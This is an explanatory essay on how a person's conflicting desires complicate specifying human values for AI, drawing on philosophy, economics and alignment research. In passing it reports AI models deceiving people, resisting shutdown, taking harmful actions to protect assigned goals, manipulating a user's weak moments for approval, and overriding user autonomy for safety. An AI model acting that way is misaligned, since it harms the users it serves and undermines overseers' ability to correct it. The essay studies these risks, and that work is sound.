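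Infante and colleagues recommend a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's conflicting answers to a survey. The doctor may make those answers consistent in order to decide, without claiming that the patient held the resulting preferences all along. An assistant could likewise use 100 and 60 as working figures and admit that it had chosen them.

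### Siding with the desire the person endorses

A person's attitude to their own desires offers another way to choose between them. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drink, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. For Frankfurt, the most important second-order desire is wanting a particular desire to move one to act. His unwilling addict craves a drug but sides with a competing desire to stay off it, while his willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it.

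Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, to explain free will. His distinction also suggests that an assistant should serve the desire the person sides with. It should keep alcohol away from an unwilling drinker and stock the fridge for a willing one, even if both drink on 70% of evenings. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so its authority needs explaining, as would that of a third-order desire. Frankfurt thought that a wholehearted commitment could end the series.

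Bernheim and Rangel find a similar regress when they consider asking people which of their own choices to respect. They add that the answer may depend on when people are asked. Relying on what the drinker says before the evening assumes that choices made from a distance are the better guide, which is the point in question. At the bar, the drinker may endorse drinking. Endorsement can also reflect a bad upbringing. Huckleberry Finn was raised to believe he should turn Jim in, so an assistant that served the side he endorsed would have handed Jim over. Following Frankfurt here means assuming that what people approve of in themselves outranks what they merely want.

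Economists who use the β–δ formula often side with the long-run self instead, by leaving out β. The clear head is then worth 100 and the drink 60. One argument for this is that the drinker prefers sobriety on every day before the evening and the drink only on the evening itself. Bernheim and Rangel reply that the result depends on what one counts. Someone who rarely plans ahead but goes to the bar every night makes most of their decisions about drink at the bar. A person may also judge best in a condition that is rare.

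Bernheim and Rangel found firmer support for the long-run view in problems where a person divides a budget over time. If only decisions that settle the whole plan at once count, the best plan is the one the person favours at the outset. Nobody can observe what later selves would have chosen for days already past, so their choices can't count against it. This result doesn't extend to the drinker, because drinking and staying sober leave the days before the evening unchanged, so the choice at the bar still counts. Siding with the drinker's long-run self assumes that people judge better from a distance, which is doubtful for Ainslie's miser, whose plans are too strict.

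### Asking what a better-informed person would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI system should predict what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and act on the wishes that converge. He expected some of these wishes to conflict even then, and wanted the system not to act on those. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but the same procedure could apply to one person's motives.

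Asking what a person would want if they knew more and thought faster works best when they lack information. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this helps Fred by handing over box B. Unlike Fred, a person who drinks despite expecting a headache already knows the consequence, so more facts and faster thinking might not change what they want.

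The phrase "the people we wished we were" therefore has to settle the conflict, and it relies on the authority Frankfurt gives to second-order desires. A drinker who wishes to be temperate would end up sober. If they also wish to be the sort of person who stays until closing time with friends, the extrapolations may diverge, and the system would do nothing. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises the deeper objection that the proposal lacks a theory of what makes something capable of becoming wise. Without one, a system has no way to check whether the drinker it predicts is wiser or merely different. The method assumes that an idealised version of a person has authority over the actual one.

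### Adding the motives up or letting them bargain

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who with Sören Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal values, proposed building a utility function out of partial preferences. A partial preference is a person's judgement that one imagined situation is better than another that differs from it in a few ways. Armstrong's method weights each partial preference by its strength, adjusts the weights according to the person's preferences about their own preferences, and combines the results into one function.

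Suppose the drinker imagines the evening with and without a drink and prefers the drink with a strength of 60, then imagines the next morning and prefers a clear head with a strength of 50. They also wish the craving had less influence. If the method responds by halving the craving's weight, sobriety wins by 50 to 30. If it cuts the weight by only a tenth, the drink wins by 54 to 50. The method can always produce an answer, but nothing in the drinker's mind determines how much influence the wish should have. Armstrong accepted that no procedure is uniquely correct and aimed for a result that is good enough. The method makes a moral assumption when it converts judgements into weights and counts strong feelings for more than weak ones.

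Bargaining avoids comparing the strength of different motives. If both motives get nothing without a deal, the Nash rule described earlier divides seven evenings equally, giving each three and a half. If the drinker would otherwise keep drinking on about five evenings, the craving would lose by accepting fewer, so the bargain changes nothing. This method assumes that every motive deserves a share, including an addiction, and that a motive that already gets its way may keep its advantage.

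Motives may also conflict less than they appear to. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. They seem to be competing until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Similarly, a person's wish for a drink may be mostly a wish for company, and an evening at the bar with alcohol-free beer may satisfy both that wish and the wish to stay sober.

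London and Mohseni prove that pausing to make such distinctions raises expected utility under broad conditions. Suppose the drinker values an evening at the bar at 50 and staying in at 55. The drinker then considers evenings at the bar with and without alcohol separately, having treated them as equally likely, and values the first at 30 and the second at 70. The average is still 50, but the drinker can now choose the evening worth 70. The result requires that people expect reflection not to change, on average, how much they value an option, and that they think it might reveal a difference between versions of that option. Reflection can't remove the conflict if the drinker wants the alcohol itself. The result also depends on the assumption that the values people reach by reflection are better guides than the ones they started with.

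### Doing without a single ranking

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for one ranking. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on AI value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. They draw on Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2024 criticism of the "preferentist" approach to AI, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that aligning AI with preference data makes it safe.

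Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A barman may refuse to serve someone who is drunk, a doctor may warn a patient but not lock up their whisky, and a shop delivers what the customer orders. An assistant in each role could act properly without deciding whether the drinker really values sobriety. But the drinker's treatment would depend on which assistant they ask, and a role's norms may be unjust or fail to cover a case. The method assumes that fair agreement among those affected gives norms their authority, but it does not specify who takes part.

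In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good, as with a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza. Wang's main example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother.

An AI system that adds up weighted scores always finds a winner or a tie, so it can't identify a hard choice, in which neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. A system that lists every option not beaten on all counts would include both options, but it would also include them if they were equally good. The system could ask a person to decide, but Wang thinks this is insufficient in many settings and explores combining several models instead. Even a system that identified a hard choice could only pick arbitrarily unless it could change its own objectives, as people sometimes do by deliberating.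 Wang thinks the advantages and drawbacks of letting AI do this are unclear.

The drinker has a definite preference at any given moment, so incommensurability better describes someone who, even when calm, can't say whether evenings with old friends are worth more than mornings with their children. Treating such a choice as hard assumes that values can differ in kind, with no rate of exchange between them.

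In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object most broadly to methods that start from preferences. A preference can reflect a value, an addiction, social pressure or a passing fad, and the ranking looks the same in each case. Economists who set aside ancillary conditions, correct biases or consult preferences about preferences need outside moral judgements to decide what counts as a bias or as full information. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which describe why something matters to a person. For the drinker, such a model might include that a clear head matters because it lets them be present for their children, and that the pub matters as part of a friendship, but it would not count the craving as a value.

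This is more informative than 100 and 60, and it could help an assistant suggest meeting the friend for breakfast. But someone must still make a moral judgement about which of the drinker's reasons express values and which merely excuse the craving. Edelman and colleagues say that such models need a theory of what can count as a value, and describe the work so far as mostly theoretical.

All these methods treat the drinker's motives as fixed while the assistant works out what to do, an assumption Kanwal and Tran reject. They describe preferences as layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and argue that interaction with an AI system can reshape every layer. An assistant that offers wine each evening may strengthen the craving, while one that asks about the next morning may strengthen the plan, so its record of the drinker's values partly reflects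 its own influence. Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge a system by how it changes people's preferences over time. The changes should be coherent, well informed and free of manipulation. They should also leave people more able to act for themselves and be ones those people approve of on reflection.

For the drinker, this rules out an assistant that encourages drinking in order to have an easily satisfied user. It doesn't settle whether the drinker should become temperate or sociable if they would be content either way and approve of how they had changed. Approval is also weak evidence when the assistant helped to produce it. An outsider could ask the drinker both before and after the change, but if the answers differ, the outsider must again decide which to believe.

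## Does inner conflict make human values harder or easier to specify for AI?

Value specification means stating or learning what people value in a form that an AI system can act on. This requires working out what a person wants and building an assistant that acts on the answer. The second task would remain even if the person had a single stable ranking of preferences. Some researchers think inner conflict makes the first task harder, because a divided person has no finished set of values to copy. Others think it makes the task easier, because there is no single correct ranking to match.

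### No finished values to copy

The argument that conflict makes specification harder has three premises:

1. A system that acts for someone needs a way to tell better outcomes from worse ones.
2. A divided person offers several ways, and which one the system adopts depends on which motive it heeds and the order in which it settles the conflicts.
3. A capable system pushes hard towards whatever it has adopted, and may change the person in doing so.

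If all three are true, two careful designers could build assistants that lead the same person in opposite directions, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

For the shopper who goes by a majority of three criteria, and so prefers kettle a to b, b to c and c to a, the purchase depends on the order of comparisons. If they compare a with b and then the winner with c, they buy c. If they start with b and c, they buy a, and if they start with a and c, they buy b. An assistant could therefore determine which kettle they buy by choosing the order of the questions. However, a shopper who always trades price against quality at the same rate would buy the same kettle in any order, and experiments have found few people with truly circular preferences. Order probably matters more where people have no steady rate of exchange. Kulveit, who models the mind as interacting subprograms,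 thinks people are fairly consistent when they trade stocks for money, but exchange money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations.

The answer can also depend on when the question is asked, because the drinker prefers a clear head when asked a week ahead but the drink when asked at the bar. Kulveit points out that a system that learns by asking can pick up one motive and miss another. If its training rewards it for the user's approval, it has an incentive to offer the drink at the bar, much as a platform that maximises viewing time has an incentive to make its feed hard to put down. This supports the third premise, but the problem comes partly from the system's objective, since an assistant with no stake in the answer would gain nothing by choosing a weak moment.

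Kulveit also considers aligning AI with the whole person, including the process by which their motives settle disputes. A model trained on enough human behaviour might predict what that process would produce. Problems arise when a system tries to work out what the person would want if they could think for longer. Some subagents might gain more from the extra thinking than others, and one might take over. Even if all gained equally, they might reach a different agreement. In the earlier example of a free evening, the subagent for rest got three of the four hours because, without a deal, the person would fall asleep on the sofa anyway. If both subagents became cleverer, the one for work might think of setting an alarm, and the bargain would shift to two hours each.

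There is little evidence that people contain bargaining subagents, but human values can be hard to specify even without them. The same person may reach different conclusions about their values if they start reflecting at the bar rather than on Monday morning. How much harm this does depends on what the AI does when the conclusions differ. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, it would act only on wishes that converge, so disagreement would leave it fewer wishes to act on.

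### Nothing exact to miss

Some people think inner conflict makes values easier to specify because it leaves some preferences inexact. If a drinker torn between craving and a plan to stay sober has no exact view on whether two or three evenings a month at the pub would be best, an assistant that arranges either has made no error. Conflicting motives also agree about a great deal. Kulveit expects subagents to agree easily that it is better not to die a horrible death, and neither the drinker's craving nor the plan to stay sober favours burning down the house.

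Inner conflict can make a person's values inexact, but those values can still rule out many outcomes. A recipe that calls for a pinch of salt gives no exact amount, yet a kilo is still wrong. The range of outcomes that a divided person would accept may be wide compared with the differences between their own wishes, but tiny compared with everything a powerful system could bring about.

A second argument is that people with mixed motives already live together without agreeing on values. Suppose everyone cared only about their own dinner. Each would rule the others badly, yet they could all agree to build a machine that feeds everybody. Laws, trade and courts similarly let people who want different things cooperate. But these arrangements work partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore them. An AI system strong enough to ignore them would need good values of its own, or limits it couldn't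 remove.

A third argument is that an AI system may not need anyone's full values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, without seizing power or resisting shutdown, rather than systems they would trust to run the future. An instruction-following system checks whether an action complies with its instructions, so it never has to decide whether sobriety is better than drinking.

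Inner conflict can reach an AI assistant as conflicting instructions. On Monday a drinker says, "Don't order whisky on Friday, whatever I tell you," and on Friday they tell the assistant to order whisky. The assistant needs a rule for such cases, which is far less than a complete account of the drinker's values, and people already have such rules. For example, a Philippine bank locked clients' savings until a point each client had chosen, under an agreement the client had signed. The bank could enforce that agreement without deciding whether the saver or the spender was the real client.

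Leaving choices open, a common suggestion for a system that is unsure what someone wants, isn't neutral when that person is divided. The diner in Gul and Pesendorfer's model would pay to eat somewhere without hamburgers, so an assistant that kept every option on her menu would make her worse off. Keeping options open would also favor the drinker's craving over the plan. An assistant can reduce this problem by letting people close options themselves, as the bank did.

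### How fragile is value?

Both arguments depend on how much damage a small error in specifying human values would do. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, and that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". A system given everything people value except variety might replay one ideal experience for ever. One that left out consciousness might build flourishing societies in which nobody felt anything.

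Two standards that agree about ordinary cases can disagree about extreme ones. Someone who wants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and someone who cares only about reducing suffering, both want to cure toothache. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might empty it, since an empty universe contains no suffering. If value is this fragile, the difference between the drinker's wishes on Monday and on Friday could be enough to ruin a future that a powerful system built on either, even though a wide range of outcomes is acceptable.

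The AI researcher Katja Grace questioned how fragile value is. She observed that the usual examples of this fragility leave out a whole value, as if someone describing a face forgot to mention nostrils. A system that learned from examples of faces would make different mistakes, and most of what it produced would still look like a face. She also doubted that an imperfect AI would take control suddenly. If people could keep correcting it, the outcome would depend on whether they did so faster than it gained influence, and she did not find it obvious that they would lose.

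Alex Turner, another AI researcher, replied that the question of whether value is fragile has no single answer. In his view, fragility is how sensitive an outcome is to a particular change, given how everything else responds. The answer therefore depends on whether the change is to the goal of a system that maximises without limit, the goal of one designed to optimise only mildly, or the training of one that learns. Two people could agree about human values and still disagree about whether value is fragile because they were imagining different AI systems.

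Suppose someone divides 100 hours a month between work and friends, and the value of the month is the square root of the product of the two amounts of time. They currently spend 50 hours on each, which is the best division. An AI system then rearranges their time according to its own copy of their values.

| The system's copy of their values | What the system can change | Hours of work, hours with friends | Value of the month |
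|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Everything | 50, 50 | 50 |
| Gives work 60% of the weight instead of half | Everything | 60, 40 | 49 |
| Leaves out friends | Ten hours | 60, 40 | 49 |
| Leaves out friends | Everything | 100, 0 | 0 |

A moderate error in the weights reduces value by 2%, even when the system has complete control. Leaving out friends also reduces value by 2% if the system can move only ten hours, but it eliminates all the value if the system can move every hour. The result also depends on how the two goods combine. If value were the square root of the hours of work plus the square root of the hours with friends, the omission would reduce value by at most 29%.

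When a person is divided, a system that counts all of their motives but is unsure of the weights risks an error like the one in the second row. A system that sides with one self and discards the other risks an error like the one in the last row. If it served only the drinker's plan and ignored what the pub means to them, it might leave them sober but friendless. The drawback of counting every motive is that an addiction gets some weight too.

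### Other people, and oneself next year

Carlsmith notes that the usual argument for fragility applies to humans as well as machines, since people differ slightly in psychology from one another and from their own later selves. If small differences become disasters under strong optimisation, a human with unlimited power would endanger everyone else. A person would even have reason to fear their own later self, who might have read a book or fallen in love and no longer want quite the same things.

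Ordinary life is a poor test of how fragile value is, because no neighbour has ever had the power to rearrange the world. Most people don't think of their neighbours as catastrophes, but this is weak evidence that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky said. One could also conclude that nobody should have such power. Carlsmith does not endorse the extreme view that a person can trust only their present self, and he thinks many humans would use great power far better than a machine with an arbitrary goal.

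One reason for hope is that people's values often refer to other people's values. A mother who wants her son to have the life he chooses doesn't need to share his tastes, and giving her more power need not lead her to impose her own. Conflict within a person also leaves room for hope because, as Ainslie noted, it is only partial. A drinker's evening and morning selves have more in common than two strangers with unrelated goals, though addiction can reduce what they share.

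Carlsmith's extension weakens the claim that copying a person's values is dangerous because of inner conflict. Even if the drinker had no conflict this evening and a system copied their values perfectly, those values would change over the years, and a system that kept optimising for this evening's values would come to govern them badly. Limits on the system's power, and the chance to correct it later, would protect people with and without inner conflict.

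### Recognising a cat and making the most catlike picture

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile when a system optimises hard for long-term outcomes, but he thinks that motives to refuse dangerous actions tolerate more error. Image classifiers can recognise cats well even in unfamiliar photographs, although they make some mistakes that no human would. Producing the most catlike image possible is much harder, and when researchers search for the input that most strongly activates part of an image network, they often get patterns that look like noise. Refusing to seize power is more like recognising cats, since the system only has to recognise a dangerous option and reject it.

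Suppose Bob and Sally understand honesty slightly differently and would disagree about some strange cases. Someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to deceive them there. Similarly, an AI system whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours might still be honest whenever it matters, although the difference makes its behaviour harder to predict. Carlsmith notes that nobody has made a case for the fragility of motives like honesty comparable to the one for the fragility of value.

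A system that follows rules about actions would lack a single lasting utility function. It would refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing led it to tell five lies later, so what it tries to bring about changes from moment to moment. Carlsmith sees no reason this would stop an advanced system from working well. If he is right, designers need not rid AI systems of the kind of inconsistency over time found in people.

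Carlsmith also describes how such rules can fail, often in ways familiar from personal rules. A system told to make money without lying may find a harmful method that involves no lies, as a dieter who gives up dessert may start eating cheese instead. A rule with too little weight gives way when the stakes are high, but a system whose rule has infinite weight may fixate on the smallest chance of breaking it. Carlsmith thinks the approach might work, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

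### What language models know about conflicting values

Earlier researchers expected that even stating what people value would be very hard. In 2016 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that human preferences are complex and "often contradictory", and that extracting them safely would not be easy. He compared a badly instructed AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron.

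In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made specifying human values easier than Soares and his colleagues had expected. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, so one could ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers.

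Later studies have tested models on conflicts between values. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) asked language models which of two values should come first in settings such as banking, marketing and streaming, and compared their answers with those of AI practitioners and a representative sample of Americans. The models' rankings correlated very strongly with those of both groups. But when fairness conflicted with privacy, some models gave no clear preference in more than half of their answers. This may be the right answer if the people concerned are equally torn, though it doesn't help anyone who needs a decision.

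Agreement with a large group is also little help in resolving a conflict inside one person. A model could match the average American perfectly and still fail to identify whether this drinker's plan or craving deserves more weight. It might also resolve the conflict without being asked. The models in *Are We Aligned?* consistently put safety above human autonomy, and a personal assistant with the same priorities would tend to keep the whisky from the drinker.

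Human values conflict in patterns that a system can learn. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests models on 12 pairs of opposed values, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare. The pairs come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and opposed ones across from each other. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies a model of human politeness, which weighs being informative against being kind, to measure how language models make the same trade-off. Tools like these can help describe a conflict accurately, but they don't determine how to resolve it.

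Language models, like people, lack a stable ranking of values. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews research showing that models have structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities shift when researchers ask for open-ended responses instead of multiple-choice answers. Some people are similarly inconsistent when they choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. A designer who used a model's judgement to measure human values would have to decide how to ask the question, and that decision would partly determine the answer.

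Language models also learn mostly from what people write. Kulveit warned in 2018 that many proposals for aligning AI deal only with the conscious part of the mind, which narrates and justifies what a person does and attends closely to social norms. A system that learned from this part alone might pick up what people think they ought to want. But some writing goes beyond self-justification. John Cheever's journals record both his drinking and his guilt about it, so a model trained on text like this can learn about both sides of a conflict.

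### Acting on what a system knows

Knowing what people value doesn't make a system act on it, just as a burglar may know that a family treasures its jewellery and still steal it. Carlsmith still thinks this knowledge helps. Evolution couldn't make early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Language models, however, learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to shape their motives. He acknowledged in 2025 that models sometimes deceived people or resisted shutdown, but observed that they mostly did so for goals people could recognise, such as finishing a task. This is only partly reassuring, since an assistant can do great harm to finish a task.

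Most of this second job would be just as hard if people had no inner conflicts, because a system that ignored its user's wishes would ignore consistent ones too. But conflict adds a difficulty when developers train a system on people's ratings. People who rate a reply as soon as they read it judge it in whatever state it has put them in, so training may favour replies that please them briefly over ones they are glad of later. Developers could also collect ratings the next morning, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give each set.
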